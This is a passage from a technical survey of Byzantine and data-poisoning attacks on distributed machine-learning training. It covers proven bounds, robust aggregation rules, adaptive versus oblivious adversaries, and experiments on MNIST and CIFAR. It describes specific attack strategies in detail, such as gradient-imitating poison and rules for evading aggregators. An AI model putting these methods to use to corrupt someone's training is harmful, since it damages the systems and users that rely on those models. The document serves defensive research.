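The equivalence paper of 2022 had already derived a similar limit for personalised learning, where each honest worker has its own preferred model. If f of the n workers are poisoned, no algorithm can guarantee a shared model whose distance from the average of the honest workers' preferred models is less than f/(n − f) times the largest distance between any two of them. This holds even if every honest worker supplies unlimited data to reveal its preferred model. With ten poisoned workers out of 100, the fraction is one ninth. The example above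 reaches this limit, since 0.35 is a ninth of 3.18.

The same kind of argument limits how fast training can approach the floor when workers compute gradients from single random examples. After T rounds, sampling alone leaves the honest workers' average gradients with a variance of about σ²/T, and putting this in place of ζ² gives an error of order (f/n)·σ²/(μT). Training without attackers already has a sampling error of order σ²/(nμT), and the two add up to

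(f + 1)/n · σ²/(μT).

With ten poisoned workers out of 100, this part of the error is 11 times as large as it would be without attackers. Ignoring constants, training then needs about 11 times as many rounds to bring it down to the same level.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also proved an upper bound that holds against Byzantine workers. Each honest worker sends its momentum, and the server combines the messages with a trimmed mean. Although the f Byzantine workers may send any vectors, the excess loss falls to the order of (f/n)·ζ²/μ as training goes on. This method, designed for the stronger attacker, therefore already reaches the best possible order against the weaker one, so a method designed for poisoned workers could improve only the constants.

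The bounds on speed match less closely. The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor that depends on the condition number L/μ, the ratio of the gradient's maximum rate of change to the curvature constant μ. When L/μ is large, the analysis does not rule out faster training.

### What the matching bounds leave open

The result for the excess loss assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the excess loss by a constant times the squared length of the gradient. Some nonconvex losses satisfy it, such as θ² + 3 sin² θ, which has bumps on its slopes but only one stationary point. A loss with two valleys and a hill between them violates it, because the gradient at the top of the hill is zero while the excess loss is positive.

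The argument works without the inequality if we only ask for an approximate stationary point. In the example, the gradient of the honest loss is as long as the distance to the best model, so its squared length is at least f/(n − 2f) · ζ²/4 in one of the two runs. Any guarantee that covers nonconvex losses must also cover this quadratic, so it cannot give a smaller bound. Allouah and colleagues proved an upper bound of order κζ² for nonconvex training, which is of the same order because a good rule has κ of order f/n.

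The two bounds have the same order, but their constants are far apart. With ten corrupted workers out of 100, the example shows that the gradient may have to be as long as 0.18ζ, while the theorem for the trimmed mean guarantees only that it is at most 1.8ζ. So a poisoned worker might do much less harm than a Byzantine one, and both bounds would still hold.

The bounds also describe the worst case, in which an attacker can give a worker any data. They cover only untargeted attacks, not backdoors.

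### Wrong labels and the plain mean

Peng and colleagues restrict the attacker further. Their poisoned workers have correct inputs and false labels, which limits how unusual their gradients can be. Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's average gradient and the honest mean, at any θ. The mean of all n gradients is then off by at most

(f/n) · A,

because the corrupted workers make up a fraction f/n of the average. This holds for any fraction of poisoned workers, even a majority. For a Byzantine worker A has no limit, and the bound is useless.

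The error of robust rules depends instead on the honest workers. Let D be the greatest distance between any honest worker's average gradient and the honest mean. Peng and colleagues show that no rule that tolerates arbitrary messages can guarantee an error below f/(n − 2f) times D, as long as this fraction is less than 1. With ten corrupted workers out of 100, the fraction is 0.125, compared with 0.1 for the mean, so the mean has the better guarantee if A and D are equal.

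The difference grows with the number of corrupted workers. The table shows the part of the squared gradient that more training cannot remove, for nonconvex losses when A and D are of the same order. The figures are multiples of D² and ignore constants.

| Rule | 10% of workers have false labels | 40% of workers have false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.016 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | 0.1 | 0.4 |
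| Lower limit for any algorithm | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The lower bound holds for every algorithm without information about which workers are corrupted. When 10% of workers are corrupted, the mean and the trimmed mean have guarantees of the same order. When 40% are corrupted, the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times the mean's.

This lower limit is proportional to (f/n)², whereas Farhadkhani and colleagues' lower limit is proportional to f/n. The two are consistent because they use different measures of how much honest workers differ. In the example with 80 honest workers at 0 and ten at 3.18, the mean squared distance ζ² is 1 and the greatest squared distance D² is about 8, so (f/n)·ζ² is 0.1 and (f/n)²·D² is 0.08.

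Whether A and D are similar depends on the data. Peng and colleagues analyzed this for softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. Its gradient on an example is at most twice as long as the input, even if the label is false. If each honest worker holds a single class, an honest gradient can be about as far from the mean as a poisoned one. If all the honest workers draw from the same distribution, D is small and A stays large, so robust rules should do better.

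In their experiments, the attacker gave one of ten workers false labels, either by changing each label b to 9 − b or by assigning the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. On MNIST with softmax regression, the mean was clearly the worst rule when the data were identically distributed. When each worker held one class, every rule lost a good deal of accuracy, and the mean lost the least. With one class per worker, the mean was also the best rule for a small neural network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR10, while the trimmed mean failed. With identically distributed data, these networks did well under nearly every rule, including the mean.

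These experiments were small, and nearly all used a single poisoned worker. The mean is also a risky choice if the server is wrong about the attacker, since a single Byzantine worker can control it. The mean's advantage comes from the limit on A, not from honest computation alone, because an attacker who can write inputs as well as labels can give a single example any gradient, as the earlier regression example showed. Cryptographic proofs could let a server check that a worker's messages match a dataset it committed to beforehand and that its inputs lie within an allowed range. The mean's guarantee would require both checks.

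### Models that poison cannot reach

The limit on gradients also restricts which parameters a model can reach when trained on poisoned data. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) consider an attacker who wants training to end at particular parameters w. The attacker adds examples to a clean dataset, and the trainer trains from scratch on the mixture. Training can stop at w only if the gradients of the clean and the poisoned examples cancel there.

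For least squares, where one example can have any gradient, this is always possible, however small the share of poison. Logistic regression is different. Label the two classes +1 and −1, and let t be the label times w·x, so that t is positive when w classifies the example correctly. The inner product of the example's gradient with w is

−t/(1 + eᵗ).

For a misclassified example with t = −2, this is 1.76, and it grows without limit as t becomes more negative. For a correctly classified example, it is negative but never below about −0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. At larger t, the model fits the example so well that the gradient approaches zero.

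An attacker usually wants parameters that misclassify the clean data, so the clean examples contribute positive values. The poisoned examples have to cancel these with negative values, each at most 0.28 in magnitude. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples must therefore be at least the average value over the clean data divided by 0.28. If that average is 1.76, the attacker needs at least 6.3 poisoned examples for every clean one. If it is 0.028, one poisoned example for every ten clean ones may be enough. If it is negative, this minimum does not apply.

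For linear models with two classes and unrestricted inputs, Lu and colleagues proved that a ratio above the threshold is also sufficient. For neural networks, they proved only that the last layer imposes a similar condition. An attacker who meets it may still be unable to reach w, because the gradients in the other layers must also cancel.

A Byzantine worker faces no such threshold when the server uses plain averaging. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which covers logistic regression, because that theorem concerns personalised learning with an unlimited number of examples. In that setting, the poisoned worker's influence on the shared model comes from the penalty, not from its share of the data.

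Lu and colleagues tested how much protection the threshold gives. They first changed the parameters of trained models directly, within a set distance, to lower accuracy as much as possible, then tried to reach the same parameters by adding poison and retraining. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points and the amount of poison as a share of the clean data. The last column is their estimate of the poison needed to reach the altered parameters.

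| Model | Accuracy without attack | Parameters changed directly | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 129% |

Most of the damage came well below the threshold. Poison equal to 10% of the clean data lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 63.8 points, although the estimated threshold was 115%. The threshold is the amount of poison needed to reach one exact set of parameters, and a nearby set may be almost as bad. It therefore limits the attacker's precision more than the harm. The estimated thresholds are also higher than the proven bounds, which are about a quarter as large for ten classes.

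The poisoned inputs in the table were not restricted to the range of real data. When Lu and colleagues imposed that range, 10% poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 26.8 points instead of 63.8, and that of the convolutional network by 12.5 instead of 20.1. Checking pixel values is much simpler than using any of the robust estimators, and here it prevented a large part of the damage.

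They also tried Sever, which had previously been tested on linear models. It reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 9.6 to 5.6 points with 3% unrestricted poison, and from 20.1 to 16.6 points with 10%. It helped less when the poison stayed within the range of real data, which did less damage even without Sever.

### Poison that imitates false gradients in neural networks

A poisoned worker must also commit to its examples before training starts. To measure the effect of requiring honest gradients alone, Bouaziz and colleagues lifted that restriction and let an attacker who knows the current parameters rewrite its images at every step. This attacker does not see the honest examples in the batch, so it estimates their gradients from similar data. The researchers compared it with an attacker who has the same knowledge but may send any gradient.

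They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR10, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy. With plain SGD and averaging, all three attacks they tried brought accuracy down to about 10% when false gradients made up 1% of each batch. When the attacker had to produce images instead of gradients, two of the attacks only slowed training slightly. The third still caused three of four runs to diverge with 1% poison, although every image had valid pixel values.

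Changing the optimiser weakened the poisoning attack much more than the gradient attack. With Adam, which rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, 1% false gradients still reduced accuracy to 10%. Poison mostly slowed training. Without an attack, the best validation accuracy was 67.1%, reached after four epochs (passes through the data). With 1% poison, it was still above 66%, after five or six epochs. With 20% poison, it was between 61% and 63%, after 17 to 34 epochs.

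Robust aggregation gave only partial protection. Bouaziz and colleagues used Multi-Krum, a relative of Krum that averages several mutually close messages, and set it to tolerate 10% corruption. They tested it against the attack that had defeated plain SGD by imitating a small shift away from the honest mean. The rule accepted about nine in ten of the poisoned gradients, and accuracy fell sharply with 5% poison. The attack stays within the spread of honest gradients, so having to use real images hinders it less than it would hinder an attack that requires extreme vectors. At 1% poison, the rule accepted just as large a share of the poisoned gradients, but the attack did not always succeed.

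The poison did the most harm when pixels could take any value, less when they had to be valid, and least when each image had to stay close to a real one. Stopping training early, at the point of best validation accuracy, also limited the harm. A small vision transformer trained with an Adam-like optimiser was vulnerable too, but only to larger shares of poison, and the attack was far less successful.

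An attacker who writes the examples once, before training, has to anticipate how the parameters will change. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Bouaziz and colleagues say they knew of only one earlier claim that such fixed poison could make a neural network useless. That attack had to poison at least 80% of the training data, and it still did less damage than false gradients do.

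## Why can Byzantine workers do more harm on new data than poisoned ones?

Farhadkhani and colleagues found guarantees of the same order for Byzantine and poisoned workers, but these guarantees concern the training loss, which is the loss on the examples that the honest workers hold. Users of a model care about its loss on new examples. The difference between the two losses is the generalisation error. Boudou and colleagues proved in 2026 that Byzantine workers can make it larger than poisoned workers can.

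For years, models in experiments had usually done worse on test data with simulated Byzantine workers than with simulated poisoned ones. But that could have been simply because researchers had designed better attacks for Byzantine workers.

### Replacing one honest example

Boudou and colleagues measure how much a single honest example can change the trained model. Take two sets of honest data that are identical except for one example, and run the same training on both, with the attackers present each time. Call the resulting models θ and θ′. Training is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair of datasets and every example z,

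E[ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ′; z)] ≤ s,

where ℓ is the loss and E averages over the random choices made in training.

The generalisation error is then at most s. If we replace one training example with a fresh one from the same distribution and train again, the second model has, on average, the same loss on the fresh example as the first had on the original one. The two models' losses on the fresh example differ by at most s, because their datasets differ in only one example. *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) had already used uniform stability for networks of workers without a server, but it did not cover poisoned workers.

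Without attackers, one example matters very little. Suppose that no example's gradient is longer than G. The honest workers hold (n − f)m examples, so replacing one of them changes the honest mean gradient by at most 2G/((n − f)m). If the loss is convex and the step size γ is small, gradient steps do not push two models further apart, so the distance between them grows only by this amount times γ in each round. After T rounds, the loss on any example differs by at most

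2γG²T · 1/((n − f)m).

With 90 honest workers, 1,000 examples each, G = 1 and γT = 1, this is about 0.00002.

### What corrupted workers add

Boudou and colleagues studied training with SMEA, the rule that averages the n − f messages with the smallest variance in any direction. For convex losses, f poisoned workers raise the limit to

2γG²T · ( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ),

and no analysis can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With Byzantine workers, the term f/(n − f) becomes √κ, where κ is the robustness coefficient of the rule. When at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, there are cases in which the instability they add is at least of order γG²T·√(f/(n − 2f)).

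Neither added term shrinks when the honest workers collect more data. With ten poisoned workers out of 100, the limit in the example above rises from 0.00002 to 0.22.

The proof for poisoned workers compares the two runs. In each run, the server averages n − f messages, and any two sets of n − f workers have at least n − 2f workers in common. Apart from the one replaced example, the common workers, including any poisoned ones, compute gradients of the same convex loss on the same data, so their steps don't push the two models apart. Each set contains at most f workers that the other lacks, and each of these contributes a gradient of norm at most G. These workers can separate the runs by at most 2γG·f/(n − f) per round.

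Most of the instability therefore comes from the server's selection. Under plain averaging, all n workers are in both sets and poisoned workers add nothing to the limit, but they may do far more damage to the training loss.

This argument fails for Byzantine workers because no loss function relates the messages they send in the two runs. The proof instead has to compare the server's result in each run with the mean of that run's honest messages. The distance between them is at most √κ times the spread of the honest messages, and that spread is at most G. The two runs can err in opposite directions, so they can separate by up to 2γG√κ per round.

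### Three workers, one of them corrupted

With three workers and one parameter, SMEA averages the two messages closest together. Let the loss on an example z be zθ, so its gradient is z at every θ, and let every example lie between −1 and 1. The first honest worker holds 1,000 examples equal to 1, and the second holds 1,000 equal to −1. The third worker is Byzantine.

In the first run, the honest workers send 1 and −1, and the Byzantine worker sends 2. The closest pair is 1 and 2, so the server uses their mean, 1.5, although the honest mean is 0. After T rounds, θ = −1.5γT.

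In the second run, one of the first worker's examples is 0 instead of 1, so that worker sends 0.999. The Byzantine worker sees this and sends 1,000,000. The server averages the two honest messages, gets −0.0005, and ends at θ = 0.0005γT.

Without an attacker, replacing the example would have moved the model by 0.0005γT. The attack moves it by 1.5γT, about 3,000 times as far. If the attacker instead sends almost 3 in the first run and almost −3 in the second, the server accepts both, and the models end up almost 4γT apart.

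A poisoned worker must send the same message in both runs, and that message must lie between −1 and 1. Its best attack relies on a near-tie. Suppose the first honest worker holds 0s, the second holds examples equal to 0.999, and the poisoned worker holds −1s. The server averages 0 and 0.999 and moves along 0.4995. If one of the first worker's examples becomes −1, that worker sends −0.001, which is closer to −1 than to 0.999. The server then averages −0.001 and −1 and moves along −0.5005. The models end up 1.0γT apart, and the theorem's upper bound is 1.001γT.

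The Byzantine worker can react to the honest messages, and it can send messages too large to be gradients of real examples. With only the first advantage, it would have to keep its messages between −1 and 1. It could still send 1 in the first run and −1 in the second, which would put the models 2γT apart. The rest of the 4γT comes from the larger messages.

The general construction works in the same way. Half of the honest workers send G and half send −G. If f is at least n/3, the Byzantine workers and n − 2f of the honest workers that send G make up the set with the smallest variance, so the server ignores the workers that send −G. As f approaches n/2, almost every message in that set comes from a Byzantine worker. The Byzantine messages are identical, so the set's variance stays small even if they are very large, which gives the factor √(f/(n − 2f)).

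Boudou and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the server's result, but have not analysed how much this improves stability. A limit of G would at least keep every model within γGT of its starting point, so two runs could end up at most 2γGT apart. Poisoned workers can already push two runs half that distance apart when a third of the workers are corrupted, and nearly the full distance when almost half are.

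### How large the gap is

Dividing √(f/(n − 2f)) by f/(n − f) gives the ratio between the two kinds of instability:

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)).

Boudou and colleagues proved that the ratio between the generalisation errors can be of at least this order when f ≥ n/3. The table gives the values for 15 workers, ignoring constants.

| Corrupted workers | Added by poisoned workers | Added by Byzantine workers | Ratio |
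|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The ratio becomes large only when the corrupted workers are almost half of a large group. It is about 7 for 50 corrupted workers out of 101. If 40% of the workers are corrupted, it is 2.1 however many workers there are. When the ratio is this small, the ignored constants matter. For three workers the formula gives 2, while the attacks above had between 1.5 and 4 times the poisoned worker's effect.

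The step from instability to generalisation error uses a case in which each honest worker holds a single training example and only one worker's example is random. The generalisation error then equals the instability divided by 4(n − f) under either kind of attack, and this divisor is 32 when 7 of 15 workers are corrupted. The theorem establishes a ratio between the two errors, but it does not show that either is large.

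Boudou and colleagues also simulated both attacks with 15 workers, one to seven of them corrupted, over five rounds of gradient descent with one example per worker. With poisoned workers, the instability closely matched the theoretical limit. The Byzantine workers watched one honest worker's first message, then sent the most extreme value that SMEA would still accept, in a direction that depended on that message. This caused much more instability, which grew with the number of Byzantine workers. It agreed well with the theoretical upper bound once the researchers replaced the worst-case κ with an estimate from the simulation. The simulation used the linear loss and artificial data from the proof, so it tests the theorems but gives little evidence about ordinary training.

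### Why the training loss hides the gap

Both losses can be computed exactly in a small version of the example, where two honest workers hold one training example each and γT = 1. The first worker's training example is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the second's is always −1. The average honest loss on new data is −θ/4. It can be negative because the loss is linear, so only differences matter.

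If the first worker has drawn 1, the training loss is (θ − θ)/2 = 0 at every θ, so the Byzantine worker can move the model without changing the training loss. It sends 2, the model ends at θ = −1.5, and the loss on new data is 0.375. If the first worker has drawn 0, moving the model would change the training loss, so the Byzantine worker sends an enormous number, which the server discards, and training continues as it would without an attack.

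The table gives the losses averaged over the two cases. It also includes a Byzantine worker that pushes θ down in both cases, by sending 2 or just under 1, and a poisoned worker that holds an example just under 1.

| Attack | Training loss | Loss on new data | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Byzantine, pushing only when it is invisible | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
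| Byzantine, always pushing down | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Poisoned, example just under 1 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

The attack in the second row leaves the training loss unchanged but quadruples the generalisation error. A poisoned worker can't do this, because it would have to influence the model in one case and refrain in the other, and its data are the same in both.

Guarantees on the training loss don't capture this difference because they limit only how far the server's result can lie from the honest mean. That limit is the same whether the attacker always pushes in one direction or chooses the direction based on a single honest example, but the generalisation error depends on which the attacker does.

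But a larger generalisation error doesn't always mean a higher loss on new data. In the example, the Byzantine worker that always pushes down causes half the generalisation error of the other Byzantine worker but twice the loss on new data. It also does more harm than the poisoned worker, but its attack is visible in the training loss.

### Hiding the example with noise

The switching attack works only if the attacker can tell whether a particular example is in the data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if honest workers add random noise to every gradient. This is a standard way to achieve local differential privacy, which guarantees that a worker's messages reveal little about any single example.

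The attackers can average a worker's messages over T rounds, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √T. One example changes the message by at most 2G/m. The attackers can therefore detect the change reliably only if the standard deviation of the noise in each message is no larger than about G√T/m. With G = 1, 400 rounds and 200 examples per worker, this limit is about 0.1.

As the noise rises above this level, the attack becomes less and less effective, and the instability eventually falls towards zero. Below this level, the instability grows in proportion to the noise. The attackers can still detect the example, and the noise spreads out the honest messages, so Byzantine messages can lie further from the honest mean without the server rejecting them.

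In experiments with seven workers, one of them usually Byzantine, the generalisation error first rose with the noise and then fell for logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, although the results were harder to interpret. Single runs varied a great deal, so the pattern appears only in averages over many runs. In each round, the Byzantine workers searched for the most damaging message that SMEA would accept, rather than for a particular example. The experiments therefore support the predicted rise and fall, but they didn't test the switching attack.

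Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy settings usually lie in the range where noise makes the problem worse.

### Where the proofs stop

The lower bounds hold only for SMEA, because the datasets and attacks in the proofs exploit how it selects messages. Nobody has proved a gap for the trimmed mean. The upper bound for Byzantine workers covers every (f, κ)-robust rule, and the upper bound for poisoned workers covers any rule that averages n − f of the gradients.

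When fewer than one third of workers are Byzantine, the order of magnitude of the instability they can add is an open question. For ten corrupted workers out of 100, with G = 1 and γT = 1, poisoned workers can add at most 0.22, while the most Byzantine workers can add is between 0.25 and 1.5. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that the lower figure has the right order. With so few Byzantine workers, any set of n − f messages that includes theirs must also include honest messages from both opposing groups, which limits how extreme the Byzantine messages can be. If the conjecture is right, the harm that Byzantine and poisoned workers can do differs only by a constant factor in this range, which includes most realistic attacks.

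The constructions also put the honest workers at opposite extremes. The Byzantine term uses G to bound the spread among honest workers, and a refined upper bound replaces this G with √(σ² + ζ²). If all honest workers draw from one distribution and send gradients over their whole datasets, their messages differ only by about σ/√m, so the Byzantine workers can do little harm.

The gap also depends on workers reusing a fixed dataset. Boudou and colleagues point out that when honest workers draw fresh examples in every round, as in the analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues, the two attackers cause a comparable loss on new data.

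For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, there are only upper bounds. They apply to SGD with a bounded loss and a step size of at most c/(Lt) in round t, where c is a constant and L limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound for Byzantine workers again contains √κ where the bound for poisoned workers has f/(n − f), with both terms raised to the power 1/(c + 1). With c = 1 and ten corrupted workers out of 100, the Byzantine bound is about 2.6 times the other. Since there are no matching lower bounds, this difference may come from the proofs rather than the attackers.

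## Does it matter whether the attacker sees the data before corrupting it?

Byzantine workers can react to the honest workers' messages, but attackers who corrupt examples act only once, before training. A strong-contamination attacker sees the drawn sample before acting, while a Huber attacker does not. If this difference matters a great deal, keeping the training data secret can protect the trainer.

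### Committing before or after the draw

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, compared the two attackers for any fixed kind of corruption, such as adding, deleting or replacing examples. An oblivious attacker changes the distribution, within its budget, and the learner then draws independent examples from the changed distribution. An adaptive attacker sees the clean sample first and then makes the same kind of change to it. They asked whether an algorithm that withstands the oblivious attacker can always be converted into one that withstands the adaptive attacker.

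An algorithm that withstands oblivious attackers succeeds on most samples, whichever distribution the attacker chooses. It may still fail on a few samples, and these can differ from one corruption to another. An adaptive attacker can look at the sample and pick a corruption that makes the algorithm fail on it.

For example, suppose an algorithm looks at a million tosses of a fair coin and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so the answer is "yes" about 1% of the time. An oblivious attacker who biases the coin slightly barely changes that probability. An adaptive attacker can count the heads, change at most 50 tosses and get a "yes" every time.

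Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that algorithms that use the data only through averages need no conversion, because an adaptive attacker can do little more damage to them than an oblivious one. Every algorithm they knew of with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

### Drawing more data than the algorithm needs

For all other algorithms they proposed random subsampling. The learner collects a larger sample, lets the attacker corrupt it, and runs the original algorithm on a random part of it. In the coin example, the learner could collect 100 million tosses and pick a million of them at random. An attacker who may change 1% of the tosses can change the total number of heads by up to a million, but the number of heads among the chosen tosses again has a standard deviation of about 500, so the chance of a "yes" is back to about 1%.

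Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a result they first published in 2024, proved that subsampling works for every algorithm and all the standard kinds of corruption. Let N be the number of examples that the original algorithm uses, and q the number of values that the attacker may choose from for each example. Let δ be the largest acceptable difference between the two attackers' chances of bringing about any particular outcome. The learner then needs a sample of size

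M = O(N⁴(ln q)²/δ⁴).

If the attacker can only delete examples, q is 2, because each example either stays or goes.

Their proof starts from an attack that an oblivious attacker cannot imitate by committing to one fixed distribution. Suppose an attacker sees a sample of fair coin tosses and may change half of them. It can turn over whichever side is rarer, so that the sample shows only heads or only tails, each half of the time. No coin with a fixed bias produces this result. But an oblivious attacker could produce it by tossing its own coin beforehand to choose between "always heads" and "always tails".

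Blanc and Valiant showed that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack looks like a random choice among oblivious attacks. To find these oblivious attacks, they condition on a small random part of the corrupted sample. Given that part, the other randomly chosen examples are almost independent of one another, and their distribution is close to one that an oblivious attacker could have chosen. At least one of the oblivious attacks does as much harm as their average, so the attacker loses almost nothing by committing to it in advance.

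For N = 1,000, q = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a larger sample of about 5 quadrillion examples, ignoring constants. If the attacker can replace each example with any CIFAR10-sized image, ln q is about 17,000, and the sample has to be about 600 million times larger than that. The attackers are equivalent only in the sense that a polynomial increase in data cancels the advantage of seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data does not provide much more robustness than public data, and they recommend subsampling even to practitioners who are unsure which attacker they face.

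### Tasks where seeing the data helps

Some increase in the sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant's example is estimating the size of an unknown set from uniform random draws. A natural method is to count repeats. There are about 50 repeated pairs among 10,000 draws from a million values, and about five if the set has ten million values. An adaptive attacker who may delete 1% of the examples can remove one from each of the 50 pairs, which makes the smaller set look at least as large as the other. An oblivious attacker can only make some values rarer, which changes the number of repeats by about 1%. In general, for a set of up to K values, about √K examples are enough against the oblivious attacker, but about K are needed against the adaptive one.

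*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* studies a less artificial case, deciding whether Gaussian data in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, have mean zero or a mean of length at least α. When ε and α are both close to 1/√d, about d^1.5 examples are enough against an oblivious attacker, but the tester needs about d² against an adaptive one. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number rises from one million to 100 million.

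The natural test measures the length of the sum of all the examples. If the mean is zero, the sum of a million clean examples has a length of about 100,000 and points in a random direction. An attacker who sees this sum can shift 10,000 bad examples by one standard deviation in the same direction. No single bad example looks unusual, but together they lengthen the sum by 10%. An attacker who must choose the direction in advance will almost certainly pick one nearly at right angles to the sum, and the same shifts then lengthen it by only about 0.5%.

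This gap seems to disappear for algorithms that run in reasonable time. The same paper gives a fast tester that matches the d² rate against adaptive attackers, and evidence that no fast tester can do better, even under Huber contamination.

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a class of distributions on an infinite domain that a learner can estimate well when an oblivious attacker adds bad examples. If an adaptive attacker adds them, no amount of data guarantees an error proportional to the corrupted share. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's bound, which grows with ln q and is therefore infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived, and data stored in a computer can take only finitely many values.

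Even correctly labeled examples can do harm if the attacker chooses them after seeing the sample. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, let the attacker add points that all carry the true label. One classification algorithm, which is optimal on clean data up to a constant factor, had an expected error of 1/4 after the attacker doubled the size of the dataset. The algorithm kept its optimal rate when the attacker chose the points before seeing the sample. Any model in the class that fits all the examples has an error within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate, however many such points the attacker adds.

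### Why training is less exposed

Training depends on estimates of averages, and seeing the data lets an attacker increase the error in these only by a constant factor. Estimating a Gaussian mean to within α takes a number of examples proportional to d/α² whether or not the attacker sees the data. The lower bound of σ√ε on the gradient error already holds for a Huber attacker, who does not see the sample, and Sever achieves an error of the same order under strong contamination, where the attacker does.

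Moving from malicious to nasty noise roughly doubles the floor on classification error because the attacker can choose which clean examples disappear. The attacker doesn't need to see the data to cause this doubling. In the example of an input u with probability 2ε, an oblivious attacker who may alter any share ε of the distribution can flip the label on half of u's probability without seeing any examples, and the floor is again 2ε.

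Blanc, Huang and colleagues found a much larger gap for fast algorithms on a known distribution. It has the same cause, because Blanc and Valiant proved that malicious noise is equivalent to Huber contamination and nasty noise to oblivious replacement. The gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that their output doesn't change if we add two copies of one input with opposite labels to the sample.

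Knowing the attacker's budget ε can matter more than knowing whether the attacker saw the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies tests that decide between two known distributions. Testing against an adaptive attacker with budget ε takes at most a constant factor more examples than testing against an oblivious one with budget 1.01ε. However, for some pairs of distributions, a tiny relative change in ε multiplies the number of examples needed by a polynomial factor. If the analyst calibrates the standard robust test to an ε that is slightly too low, the test can fail completely, even with more data.

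### Choosing which workers to corrupt

An attacker that corrupts whole datasets may also get to choose which ones. Konstantinov and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker, both of which see all n datasets. A "fixed-set" attacker controls f sources that were chosen independently of the data, as when hackers have broken into particular hospitals. A "flexible-set" attacker inspects the data before picking which f datasets to rewrite. The attacker in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) resembles the first kind, since it inspects the honest batches and adds its own but cannot remove any honest ones.

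The corruption term in their bound on the excess loss, (f/n)/√m, holds for a fixed-set attacker. For a flexible-set attacker, they proved only a term of order

(f/n)^(1/4)/√m.

With 1,000 examples per source and 10% of the sources corrupted, the two terms are 0.003 and 0.018, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 0.1% corrupted, they are 0.00003 and 0.006, so the second is almost 180 times the first.

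Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root is an artefact of their proof. Because the attacker decides which honest sources survive, the proof requires the data from every possible set of survivors to be representative at once.

The effect appears much smaller in the earlier example of 100 workers with 1,000 coin flips each. Ten corrupted workers that reported 540 heads each raised the overall share by 0.4 points. A flexible-set attacker would replace the ten workers with the fewest heads, who average about 472. This raises the share by 0.68 points, because the attacker also gains from removing the low totals. The increase is 1.7 times as large, and this ratio grows only like the square root of a logarithm as the corrupted share shrinks.

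Kamath and colleagues' rate for learning a discrete distribution from batches supports this suspicion, because it holds even if the attacker sees the data before choosing which batches to replace. With 0.1% of batches corrupted and 1,000 examples per batch, their error is about 0.00008, ignoring constants. Training on an estimate with a total variation error of t gives an excess loss of at most 2t, for losses between 0 and 1. So the fourth root is unnecessary when examples can take only finitely many values, the corrupted share is small and there are enough sources. Nobody has proved this for general classes of model.

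### Attackers who watch the training

All these theorems let the attacker act once, whereas a Byzantine worker acts in every round. Blanc, Lange and colleagues point out that research on online learning uses "adaptive" differently, to describe an attacker who changes later inputs in response to the algorithm's earlier behaviour.

Subsampling helps because the attacker cannot predict which examples the learner will pick. During training, a Byzantine worker can learn something about the choices already made from each new model and use it in its next message. The server also has no large pool of finished messages to sample from. It could treat each worker's message as one example and pick 100 workers at random per round, but with q = 2 and δ = 0.1 the theorem would require about 480 billion workers and would cover only one round.

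A Byzantine worker can learn a lot about the honest gradients even if it never sees an honest message. With plain SGD, the server sends every model to all the workers, so the attacker can recover the last round's aggregated gradient by subtracting the new model from the previous one and dividing by the step size. If all workers draw from the same distribution, the attacker can also estimate the honest gradients from its own clean data. It may need even less information against the trimmed mean. In the earlier worked example, the attackers could cause the largest possible error knowing only which direction to push.

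### What honest gradients are worth in experiments

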